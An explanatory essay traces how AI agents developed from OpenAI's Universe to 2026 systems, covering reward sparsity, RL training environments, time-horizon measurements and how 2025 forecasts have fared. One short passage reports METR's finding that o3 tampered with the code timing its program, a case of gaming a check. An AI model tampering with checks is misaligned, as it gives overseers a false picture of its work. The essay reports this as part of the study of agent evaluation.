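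OpenAI also spent some of this time on other approaches. In May 2023 its researchers published a method for judging each step of a solution, an idea that DeepSeek later tried and abandoned. This supports Patel's claim that researchers had to eliminate alternatives before the simple method looked obvious. DeepSeek knew from o1 that long reasoning worked, and it released R1 four months after o1 and less than a month after V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek had been experimenting with RL for longer than that, but its quick release after o1 suggests that OpenAI spent much of its delay finding out what would work.

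It is less clear whether agents will take as long. Patel had a single case, and some of the work done in those 18 months may be reusable for agents. Developers in 2025 know how to run RL on large language models at scale and have the software to do it, which was not true in 2023. Patel could reply that computer use will bring its own problems, but his argument would then depend more on those problems than on the delay before o1.

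### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same history. In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to "get the full thing too early", especially by aiming at agents too soon. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz agreed that nobody can usefully unlock a capability before the groundwork exists. Once it exists, he wrote, capabilities "tend to happen quickly, without having to do too much extra work". Karpathy expected agents that could do an employee's job to take about a decade, which Mowshowitz said "seems like an eternity to me". He thought people could quickly solve much of what held agents back if they put in the work.

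The two views are closer than they sound. Mowshowitz doesn't define "quickly", and most people would count 18 months as quick. That is fast compared with the bicycle, though it would seem slow to someone who expects agents next year. His claim is also partly about the amount of extra work, while Patel is talking about calendar time, much of which can go into discovering which work to do.

Mowshowitz's claim has the same weakness as Crawford's model. If "the groundwork" means whatever was in place when a capability first worked, then capabilities will always seem to follow soon after it. Someone in 2016 who thought the success at Go had laid the groundwork for general agents would also have expected them soon, and Mowshowitz could now say that the groundwork wasn't there. His rule helps with a forecast only if the forecaster can recognise the groundwork in advance.

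Still, his rule fits recent AI better than a rule based on the bicycle would. Crawford pointed out in 2019 that today, once an innovation looks possible, several funded teams rush to bring it to market, and gaps of several decades have almost disappeared. In the model of n teams above, ten times as many teams cut the wait to a tenth. Drais was an aristocrat working in his spare time, while OpenAI, Google and their competitors have thousands of researchers looking for the next step.

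### What a forecaster can infer from a complete stack

If the stack for a valuable AI capability is complete and many well-funded teams are working on it, the wait seems much more likely to be months or a few years than decades. Chain-of-thought prompting came at most 20 months after GPT-3, o1 about 18 months after GPT-4, and AlexNet three years after ImageNet. These examples probably make the typical wait look shorter than it is, because they are all successes and leave out capabilities that current models could support but nobody has thought of.

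A forecaster usually can't know whether all the necessary parts are in place. Few people would have listed telescopes as a requirement for flag signals, or, in 1966, a million labelled photographs as a requirement for computer vision. A list of parts that looks complete is some evidence, but weaker than it seems, because people leave off the parts they don't know about.

Attempts that fail provide better evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the stack for some capability is complete. If it is, she expects the teams working on it to succeed after 18 months on average, at a constant rate. If it isn't, they can't succeed until somebody supplies the missing part. After three years without success, the probability of seeing no success from a complete stack is e^(−2), or about 13.5%. Her confidence that the stack is complete should fall to

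0.5 × 0.135 / (0.5 × 0.135 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 12%.

The calculation assumes that the teams are trying enough different things. If they all share the same wrong idea, their failures are much weaker evidence about the stack. A carpenter in 1800 could have built Drais's machine, but inventors had by then been thinking about human-powered carriages for nearly four centuries, so a forecaster could reasonably have concluded that some essential part didn't exist yet.

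## What did AI agents need before they could work?

An early attempt at AI agents failed. In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform that let an agent use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on it, now thinks it was so early that OpenAI shouldn't have been working on it. Comparing Universe with the agents of 2025 shows what was missing and how much work it took to supply it.

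### Universe and World of Bits

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) introduced about a thousand environments, most of them Flash games that ran in a web browser. Only 100 of the Flash games came with the reward that reinforcement learning requires. Many of these games showed a score on the screen, so OpenAI trained a small neural network to read it.

The release also included 80 small browser tasks called Mini World of Bits, which ranged from clicking a particular button to replying to a contact in a simulated email program. In a more realistic task, the agent received the details of a flight and had to search for it on a recorded copy of a booking site. More than eight years later, Erdil and Patel were still discussing when agents would be able to book a flight.

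OpenAI had high hopes for the platform. In *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI, Clark (2016) took the time he and his colleagues had spent building it as a sign that competition in AI would now centre on environments and computation rather than fixed datasets. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) presented the web tasks as a research platform of their own, because games lacked the realism of tasks people do on the internet.

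The agents did well at some games. After an hour of training, one scored +17 out of 21 at a sped-up version of Pong, while human players scored −11. The agents did worse on browser tasks. On some of them, RL failed because the agent rarely found a sequence of actions that worked, though it could learn the same tasks by imitating recordings of people. OpenAI later replaced Universe with a library of old video games.

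In the October 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy explained what had gone wrong with early agents. At OpenAI he had distrusted the fashion for training agents on games, because he wanted something more like an accountant, which would do knowledge work on real web pages. But an agent that presses keys and clicks at random gets rewards too rarely to learn from them, and it will "burn a forest" of computing without making progress. He said it lacked the power of representation that a neural network gets from pre-training on text, so developers had to build the language model first.

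Karpathy was speaking with hindsight, but OpenAI had seen part of the problem in 2016. When it announced Universe, it wrote that solving it would take an agent far beyond the reach of current techniques. It also complained that researchers started each agent from scratch and let it "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials". OpenAI proposed giving agents a wide enough range of tasks that they would pick up knowledge of the world and reuse it. OpenAI was right that agents needed this knowledge, but they eventually got it from reading text rather than from playing thousands of games. Alec Radford and Tom Brown, who are credited on Universe, were later lead authors on OpenAI's papers about the first GPT and GPT-3, respectively.

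### Why random clicking teaches an agent so little

Suppose a task takes six steps, with ten options at each step, only one of them right. An agent that picks at random completes the task with probability (1/10)^6, or once in a million tries on average. At ten seconds a try, its first reward would take almost four months. An agent in Universe had far more than ten options, since it could in principle click on any pixel of a 1,024-by-768 screen.

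If a language model has already read enough about forms, buttons and flights to pick the right option 90% of the time, it completes the six-step task with probability 0.9^6, or about 53%.

As with R1-Zero, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and if it clicked at random, all 16 attempts would fail in nearly every group. Some of those attempts might get five steps right, but a reward that comes only at the end doesn't reflect this.

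| Right choice at each step | Success over 6 steps | Groups of 16 six-step attempts with a success | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (random) | 0.0001% | 0.0016% | practically never |
| 50% | 1.6% | 22% | practically never |
| 90% | 53% | almost all | 0.5% |
| 99% | 94% | almost all | 61% |

An agent can start learning with well below a 90% chance of success at each step. At 50%, it would still succeed at least once in about one group of attempts in five. Once RL had raised that chance to 60%, successes would come three times as often, so learning speeds up as long as the agent succeeds often enough to start.

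The last column shows why the problem comes back when tasks get longer. The same model that succeeds about half the time over six steps succeeds once in 200 attempts over 50 steps. To succeed 53% of the time over 50 steps, it would need to be about 98.7% accurate at each step. These figures assume that a single wrong choice ruins the attempt and that errors are independent. An agent that notices and undoes its mistakes can do much better.

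For the web tasks of the time, the first assumption was often fair. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) wrote that one mistake can ruin the entire sequence of actions when an agent books a flight or replies to an email, and that learning stalls if the agent can't find a sequence that succeeds. They took a few human demonstrations, worked out the general pattern of each (click on a text box, then type something), and let the agent explore only actions that fitted the pattern. In the example, this reduces the ten options at each step to two or three.

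Researchers could also get round sparse rewards without demonstrations. The 2019 paper *Learning to Navigate the Web* describes an agent that trained on easier, automatically generated instructions before the full ones. It succeeded every time on several difficult World of Bits tasks, and the researchers tested it on forms that allowed 14 million different instructions. So Karpathy's explanation is a little too strong if it means that nothing could work without a language model. But somebody had to arrange for the easier instructions, and learning to fill in one family of forms doesn't teach an agent how to handle email.

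Later work on the same small tasks shows more clearly what the language model contributed. In 2022 Peter Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind reached roughly human performance by combining RL with imitation of 2.4 million demonstrations, which 77 people had recorded over about 6,300 hours. A year later Geunwoo Kim and colleagues reported better results than earlier RL and imitation methods on the tasks they tried, using a version of InstructGPT and only a handful of demonstrations per task. Their model read the page's code instead of looking at the screen, which made the job easier, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a model trained on text already had most of what the earlier system had learned from thousands of hours of demonstrations.

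Karpathy calls pre-training a "crappy evolution". A zebra runs within minutes of its birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. Pre-training gives an agent a starting point, much as evolution did for the zebra.

### One loop, many models

Once good language models existed, programmers could quickly build agents around them. Auto-GPT appeared at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4. The user typed in a goal, and the program prompted GPT-4 for the next command, carried it out, sent back the result and repeated the process. Within weeks, Auto-GPT became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, but users soon found that it tended to get stuck repeating the same steps or lose track of the goal.

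Auto-GPT's popularity was weak evidence of how well such loops worked, but other researchers measured their performance. WebArena, published in July 2023, tested agents on 812 tasks using realistic copies of websites. An agent based on GPT-4 completed about 14% of the tasks, while people completed about 78%.

Agents might have needed a better loop or a better model. One way to tell which is to keep the loop the same and change the model. The SWE-bench team, whose test asks AI systems to fix real faults in software projects, has done this since 2025 with mini-SWE-agent. The agent itself is about 100 lines of code. It lets the model type commands into a terminal, adds the output to the conversation and repeats, with no special tools for searching or editing files. These are some of the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems screened by human reviewers.

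| Model in mini-SWE-agent | Model released | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 65% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 74% |

With practically the same loop, the best of these models solved more than three times as many problems as GPT-4o, a gain of 52 points. Better software also helped, but less. In August 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 33% of the problems with Agentless, a more elaborate program that led the model through fixed stages. That was about 11 points more than GPT-4o solved with the loop.

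However, flaws in the benchmark distort these scores. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Faulty tests lower the scores of the strongest models, while leaked solutions raise scores, probably more for recent models than for old ones. Neither is likely to explain a gap as large as the one between 22% and 74%, but they make its exact size unreliable.

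Agents needed more than better pre-training, although the table doesn't show this. Between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, developers had begun to train models by RL on this kind of work, with a terminal, a code base and a set of tests. The program around the model could stay at 100 lines because the model had learned in training to do much of what the program would otherwise have had to handle.

### Building places to practise

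DeepSeek's researchers expected this work to be fairly simple. They wrote in their R1 paper that the model couldn't use tools such as search engines or calculators, but that an RL environment for tool use was "not hard to build" and the next version should fix the problem. An update in May 2025, four months after R1, fixed it in a narrow sense, because the model could now call tools that a programmer had connected to it.

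The same paper reported less progress in software engineering. DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering tasks because each attempt took so long to evaluate, whereas a program can check a numerical answer to a mathematics problem almost instantly. R1 solved only 49% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42% for V3.

An environment for an agent needs a starting state, tools that change it and a way to check whether the agent succeeded. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its model V3.2 shows what was needed to produce such environments in bulk.

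| Kind of task for V3.2 | Number of tasks | Where the environments came from |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real projects on GitHub |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | A real code interpreter |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | 1,827 environments that an AI agent built |

For the software tasks, DeepSeek began with millions of reported faults on GitHub and the changes that fixed them. An AI agent then tried to install each project and run its tests. DeepSeek kept the resulting environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had passed before. This filtering left tens of thousands of environments.

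For the general tasks, an agent collected data from the web, wrote tools for using it, and proposed a problem along with a program to check the answer. It then made the problem harder step by step, adding tools where necessary. DeepSeek kept only problems that its model could solve at least once in 100 attempts, which excluded those where the model would rarely or never earn a reward.

Universe had about a thousand environments in 2016, not many fewer than the 1,827 that DeepSeek's agent built, so its main problem can't have been too few environments. Clark was right that environments would become strategically important, but that happened only once a model could sometimes succeed in them.

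Other developers were building on a similar scale. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2, from July 2025, describes more than 3,000 real tools and 20,000 invented ones for practice, and a system that could run over 10,000 isolated computers at once. In February 2026 another Chinese company, MiniMax, said it had trained its model M2.5 in more than 200,000 environments taken from real work. The companies count environments differently, so these figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

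Agents also had to keep track of long runs. GPT-4 could originally take in about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, which a few web pages would fill. DeepSeek's V3.2 can take in 128,000. The usual method compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the length. DeepSeek instead trained V3.2 to pick 2,048 earlier tokens for each token to attend to. That extra training used about 946 billion tokens, or 6% as many as V3's pre-training.

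Even 128,000 tokens wasn't always enough. V3.2 scored 51% on a test of difficult web searches, but it scored 68% when the program around it cleared old tool results from its input as the input filled up, so that it could keep working. This gain needed no training and is a clear case of unhobbling.

Models can also cheat on the checks. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to speed up a program, had sometimes tampered with the code that timed it. An agent with a terminal has many more ways to cheat than a model that only writes an answer, so developers have to work to make the checks hard to cheat.

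DeepSeek's researchers say they spent more than 10% as much compute on V3.2's post-training as on its pre-training. For R1, the figure was about 5%, though the two figures don't cover quite the same things. Both shares are small, so Patel could fairly say he guessed the right pattern. But the V3.2 report mostly describes collecting, building, testing and discarding environments, and DeepSeek doesn't say how many people did that work or how long it took.

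One environment was "not hard to build", but a capable agent needed thousands, and DeepSeek relied on AI agents to build many of them. A team in 2016 would have had to write them by hand. Because agents could build practice tasks by the time V3.2 came out, the remaining work needed to make better agents was probably less than anyone would have guessed from the effort that went into Universe.

One result in the V3.2 report suggests this may not be quick for every kind of work. Training on the general tasks improved the model's scores on other tests of tool use, but training only on software and search tasks did not. If skills carry over that poorly, developers will need new environments for each kind of job, and some jobs are much harder to imitate than a software project.

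### What was still missing in 2025

By June 2025 Patel had become sceptical about computer use, and the time it had taken to get from GPT-4 to o1 was only one of his reasons.

He thought one thing agents lacked was training data. People have put trillions of words on the internet, but very few recordings of themselves working at a computer. He quoted Besiroglu and Erdil's company, Mechanize, which asked readers to imagine training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980. Even with the necessary compute, there wouldn't have been nearly enough text. In August 2025, researchers at the University of Hong Kong and elsewhere released AgentNet, one of the larger public collections of recordings. It holds about 22,600 tasks with an average of 18.6 steps each, or about 420,000 steps in all.

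Patel said he might be wrong about this. Text alone might teach a model a lot about how programs look and behave, as the results on Mini World of Bits suggest, and RL might need few examples. Models that write good code could also generate millions of toy programs and practise on them, much as DeepSeek's agents later did with other kinds of task. He doubted this would be easy.

His second worry was slow feedback. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can see whether it succeeded, and images of a screen take more computing to process than text. R1-Zero's training needed about 650 batches of attempts and took 198 hours. The same number of batches would take 54 days if each took two hours, and about three years if each took 40 hours, a full working week.

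That calculation is a worst case. A model often works faster than a person, so a task that takes a human two hours may take it ten minutes. Developers can also reward partial progress, or start the next batch before the slowest attempts in the last one finish. But some delay remains, and DeepSeek had already given it as the reason for R1's modest results in software engineering.

Patel cared most about learning on the job. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated them five out of ten at these short, language-only tasks, but they didn't improve with practice. His human editors got better by noticing their own mistakes and working out what his audience liked, whereas a model kept nothing it had learned from one session to the next.

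He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play once, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written notes to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Models did learn within a session. After he rewrote four bad paragraphs of an essay, a model would start making good suggestions, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. Programs such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarised long sessions to save space. He found that they would then undo an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

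Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told Patel that developers could solve the problem of missing data with money. Bricken thought that even if algorithms stopped improving, data on each kind of office work would be easy and profitable enough to collect that developers could automate the work within five years. Patel disagreed. He thought that if progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because an AI that can't build up context isn't much use as an employee, however many separate tasks it can do.

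Karpathy also listed learning on the job among the things agents lacked in October 2025, along with intelligence, computer use and the ability to handle more than text. He suspected that parts of the stack were still missing.

The work left is easier to estimate for some of these gaps than for others. Developers know how to record people using computers and how to build practice environments, so forecasters can at least guess how much work those will take. But in 2025 nobody had a proven method for making a language model learn from months of work as an employee does. Patel said he could see no obvious way to add this kind of learning to existing models.

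### Are agents hard because acting is old?

Erdil had a more general reason to expect agents to be difficult. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, which questions this rule, illustrates it with a chess robot, for which picking up a piece is harder than choosing a move.

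Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement, but very little time to refine chess. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, adds that for evolution to have refined a skill, the skill must also have mattered a lot for survival and reproduction. Basic communication is old, for instance, yet computers can exchange far more information than people can. Erdil thinks being good at communicating brought little advantage while others of the same species were bad at it.

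He also offers a way to guess which skills evolution has refined. If it has refined a skill for a long time, nearly everyone should be good at it, so the gap between average and excellent people should be small. In chess the gap is huge. When Erdil and Barnett discussed this in March 2025, Erdil estimated that computers needed about 100,000 times as much computation, counting better software, to go from average club player to world champion. Barnett's example of a small gap was assembling IKEA furniture, which most people can do and few do brilliantly.

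So people will misjudge AI in a predictable way. They're impressed by what few humans can do, such as advanced mathematics, and overlook what almost everyone can do, such as adapting a plan when something goes wrong. Erdil thought this explained why models had gone from hopeless to excellent at competitive programming in five years but had improved much more slowly as agents. If he is right, we can infer little about agency from how quickly models learned to reason.

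The roboticist Rodney Brooks used evolution to argue that researchers should first build robots that could act in the world and add reasoning later. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990), he pointed out that life began about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates appeared about 550 million years ago, whereas humans have had writing for less than 5,000 years. He inferred that language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By "the essence of being and reacting", he meant the ability to move around in a changing world and sense it well enough to survive.

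Brooks's timeline is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of those three billion years went into cells and photosynthesis, which a computer doesn't need. The same dates could also mean that progress became fast once symbols had evolved, so AI researchers could skip the early stages and start with symbols. Brooks considered this reading but rejected it because robots based on symbols performed worse than his own.

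Language models have since done something close to what Brooks rejected. They learned language and a good deal of reasoning without moving around in the world, and developers then built agents on them. Karpathy put the language model first and action second, the reverse of Brooks's order. For work on a computer, the history since Universe supports Karpathy. Brooks could still be right that acting is harder, even though it did not have to come first.

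When Besiroglu and Erdil put the evolutionary argument to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, he used it to argue the opposite. He said that animals don't book flights either, and that humans differ from them in being able to make a long-term plan and carry it out in an environment evolution hasn't prepared them for. If that ability evolved recently, then by Moravec's logic AI should acquire it soon.

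Erdil answered that animals already pursue long-term goals and have most of the abilities a good worker needs. He thought humans pulled ahead mainly because language and culture let them learn from one another, which gave them far better training data than an animal can get from its own experience. Patel objected that a lion's goals come from evolution, and that a lion in the Sahara couldn't just switch to hunting lizards. Erdil thought a human without the relevant knowledge would do only slightly better.

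Erdil and Patel may have been talking about different parts of agency. Planning a tax return is certainly a recent ability, but noticing that one has walked past the same rock three times is an older one that any foraging animal needs in some form. The failures that Erdil and Barnett described in early 2025, with Claude stuck in a cave and Operator going through the same pages repeatedly, were mostly failures to notice this kind of repetition. Both models could have explained what to do. That fits Erdil's view better than Patel's, although it doesn't show how long such failures will last.

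Moravec's rule is also hard to test because people tend to quote the striking cases and leave out the tasks that count against it. Some of these tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as adding two small numbers, and others have so far been hard for both, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis.

In December 2024, Erdil predicted which work AI would automate early, including software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research. Agents did first become useful in software. But programming is recent in evolutionary terms and also has plentiful data and automatic tests, so agents' early success there fits Moravec's argument and Patel's worries about data and feedback equally well. High-level management would be a better test. Erdil considers it a new skill at which people vary enormously, but one with particularly little data. He expected AI to make managers more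 productive rather than replace them.

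## How have the 2025 forecasts about AI agents turned out?

As of late November 2026, most of the 2025 forecasts about AI agents have not reached their deadlines, and some are too vaguely worded to judge.

| Who and when | Forecast | What would settle it | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, April 2025 | Agents can book a flight by the end of 2025 | An agent books one properly | Probably right for simple bookings |
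| Erdil, April 2025 | AI can do literally everything a remote worker does around 2045 | AI fully replaces remote workers | Open |
| Besiroglu, April 2025 | In three to five years, whatever unlocked agency will look fairly simple | No agreed test. For agency itself, finishing an unfamiliar new game from Steam, an online games shop | Too early. Agents have not clearly passed the game test |
| Douglas, May 2025 | By May 2026, agents do close to a day of a junior software engineer's work | Agents do such work unaided | Right on benchmarks, doubtful in practice |
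| Douglas and Bricken, May 2025, as Patel reports them | Reliable computer use by the end of 2026, including a whole tax return | An agent finds the records, fills in the form and files it | Looks unlikely |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds by 2028 that AI does a small firm's taxes end to end | It does as well as a competent manager could in a week | Open |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns on the job as a person does | It knows a firm as well as an employee does after six months | Open |
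| Karpathy, October 2025 | About a decade until agents can work like an employee or intern | People would rather give the work to an agent | Open until about 2035 |

### What the forecasters committed themselves to

Erdil was roughly right that AI agents would be able to book a flight within months, but that forecast was more a concession than a test of his view that full automation was 20 years away. He told Patel that almost nobody has a job that consists of booking flights, so the two forecasts were compatible.

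Erdil's estimate of the longer date was also very rough. In March 2025, on a podcast with Barnett, he gave about 30 years for AI that could do any job that can in principle be done remotely. A month later, he told Patel that he expected nearly the same thing by 2045, about ten years sooner. Besiroglu said he would shorten Erdil's forecasts by five years, or 20%.

Patel's version of the Douglas and Bricken forecast is bolder than what they told him. In his June essay, Patel wrote that they expected a user to be able to say "Go do my taxes" by the end of 2026, and an agent would search email and shopping accounts, chase missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and submit the form. When Patel asked them about taxes in May, Douglas said an agent would "absolutely" handle receipts for company expense reports by the end of 2026. He expected an agent to do a whole tax return only "if someone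 cares about it", meaning someone at an AI developer would have to train a model on the tax code.

Patel took this to mean that models still wouldn't do well at tasks nobody had specifically trained them to do. Douglas thought a person-month of work would solve the problem, and that developers were focusing on coding because it was worth more. They could both be right, since a month is little work for a single task like taxes, but a month for each office task adds up to a lot.

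Patel based his own date on an analogy with language models. He thought computer use in 2025 was about where language models had been at GPT-2, and that doing a small firm's taxes would take something like GPT-4, a step that had taken language models four years. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, so those wouldn't count against his forecast.

Karpathy's forecast of a decade rested on even less evidence. He was reacting to people in the industry who had called 2025 the year of agents. When Patel asked him in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* why he had not said one year or fifty, Karpathy answered that he had watched about 15 years of predictions about AI, and that the remaining problems seemed tractable but difficult. "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me," he said.

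### Erdil's review of his 2023 forecasts

In March 2025, Erdil and Barnett reviewed how an earlier set of forecasts had turned out. These came from a November 2023 debate about AI timelines between Erdil, Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil's timelines were the longest by far, about ten times Kokotajlo's.

He had been too pessimistic about mathematics. He had expected a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad to take perhaps twice as long as now seemed likely, and two developers' models reached that score four months after the podcast. He had also expected the leading AI companies to need ten years to reach revenues of $30 billion to $100 billion a year. By 2025 he thought 2028 or 2029 was more likely, because OpenAI's revenue had roughly tripled two years running instead of slowing as he had expected.

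Erdil cared more about the revenue error. Few people earn their living by proving theorems, but revenue shows what customers will pay for. He cut his estimate for remote work from 40 years to 30.

Barnett asked Erdil why, if he kept revising his dates in the same direction, he didn't move all the way to a shorter timeline now. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised them often enough to show a bias. That was a fair answer in March 2025, but it gets weaker each time he revises them in that direction again. His main reason for keeping a longer timeline was that models had improved far more slowly at carrying out plans than at mathematics.

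### How long a task can agents finish?

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of that ability. METR gives agents more than a hundred software tasks, records how long each task takes a human expert, and estimates how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

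METR measured a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the set of tasks it used.

Progress was faster than the trend Patel raised with Erdil and Besiroglu in April 2025, when horizons seemed to be doubling every seven months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 3.6 hours in 13 months.

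The result depends heavily on how often the agent has to succeed. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, puts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success at only four hours. If h is the 50% horizon, a simple curve for the chance of finishing a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where k controls how quickly success falls off. With h at 16 hours, k = 1 gives 80% at four hours. The same curve gives 90% at about 1 hour 47 minutes and 99% at about ten minutes. METR's tasks can't pin down the ends of the curve that well, but someone who needs an agent to be right almost every time clearly can't trust it with a 16-hour task.

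METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026, having added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand but plausible, since a horizon of 16 hours in March would grow to about 50 hours by September at that rate.

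Models did much worse on tasks that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

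An agent's time horizon depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, agents will have time horizons of years to decades at 50% reliability on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicts horizons more like hours or days for the same tasks.

### New games

Besiroglu told Patel that he would revise his views substantially if an AI system downloaded an arbitrary game from Steam and played it to the end. The game would have to be new to the model, with no online tutorials and perhaps no earlier version that people had discussed. He would also revise them if OpenAI's revenue reached something like $500 billion a year, but not at $100 billion, which he already thought fairly likely. No AI developer's annual revenue is close to $500 billion.

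Agents have improved at games since Claude got stuck in Mount Moon. In August, Cotra, who now works at METR, scored her own forecasts for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June another Claude model, Fable, finished the remake, Pokémon FireRed, in about 50 hours, which Cotra thinks is close to what a typical ten-year-old would need.

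Pokémon doesn't meet Besiroglu's conditions because the internet is full of walkthroughs for it. Slay the Spire 2, a card game sold on Steam, comes closer to meeting them, although it's a sequel. Agents in one project won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty, but none of the 21 they played two levels higher. They used software built specifically for that game, so Cotra didn't count their performance as the general ability she had in mind.

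ARC-AGI-3 tests the unfamiliar part more directly. Its small interactive games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The score also depends on how many actions an AI system takes compared with people, so blind trial and error lowers it. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

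Both results come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference is large for a change in the software around the same model, and Aschenbrenner would call it unhobbling.

The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents can act only where they have read the instructions. But the ARC-AGI-3 games are short and self-contained. A commercial game may take 30 hours and require the player to remember in the last hour what a character said in the first, so ARC-AGI-3 covers only part of what Besiroglu asked for.

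### Flights, photographs and taxes

In July 2025, five months before Erdil's deadline, OpenAI said its ChatGPT agent could plan and book travel. This is the company's own description, not a measured success rate. "Book a flight properly" could also mean doing it once in a demonstration or every time on any airline's website.

OSWorld, which Tianbao Xie and colleagues published in 2024, is a broader test of computer use. It gives an agent 369 tasks in ordinary programs, including a web browser, a spreadsheet and the image editor GIMP, and a script checks the results. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12%. On a corrected version, Anthropic reported 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 73% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Douglas had also told Patel that an agent would "totally" be able to apply three effects in Photoshop by May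 2026, and given these scores he was probably right.

Speed matters too, since few people will wait an hour for an agent to do a job they could do in five minutes. OpenAI says that Astra, with updated software around it, completes tasks on a web-browsing test 1.9 times as fast as its previous model did. It also says Astra can do many everyday tasks faster than the user can. Both claims come from the company selling the model.

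Most OSWorld tasks are shorter than a tax return. Suppose a return involves 200 receipts and an agent has a 99.5% chance of classifying each one correctly. It would average 99.5% on a test that gave partial credit, but its chance of completing a return without a mistake would be 0.995^200, or about 37%. Bricken pointed out that people make mistakes on their taxes too, and said he had overpaid his own as a student. Patel wanted an agent that would notice when it was unsure and ask. Douglas expected agents to do this by the end of 2026, but thought it would be tricky to do consistently.

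No developer appears to have shown an agent doing everything in Patel's description. The nearest evidence comes from Cotra, who had given agents about an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party by the end of 2026, including invitations, food, decorations and a budget. In August she couldn't tell whether they could do it. They seemed to have every ability the task needs, but she wasn't seeing anyone use them that way. She was much surer that they couldn't organise a wedding with 100 guests, which she had given a 20% chance, because people would pay for that and she thinks she would have heard about it.

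### Agents in paid work

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agents doing a company's own work. In September 2026 it reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks agents completed successfully had needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents finished research tasks on their own.

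| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied widely by type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis.

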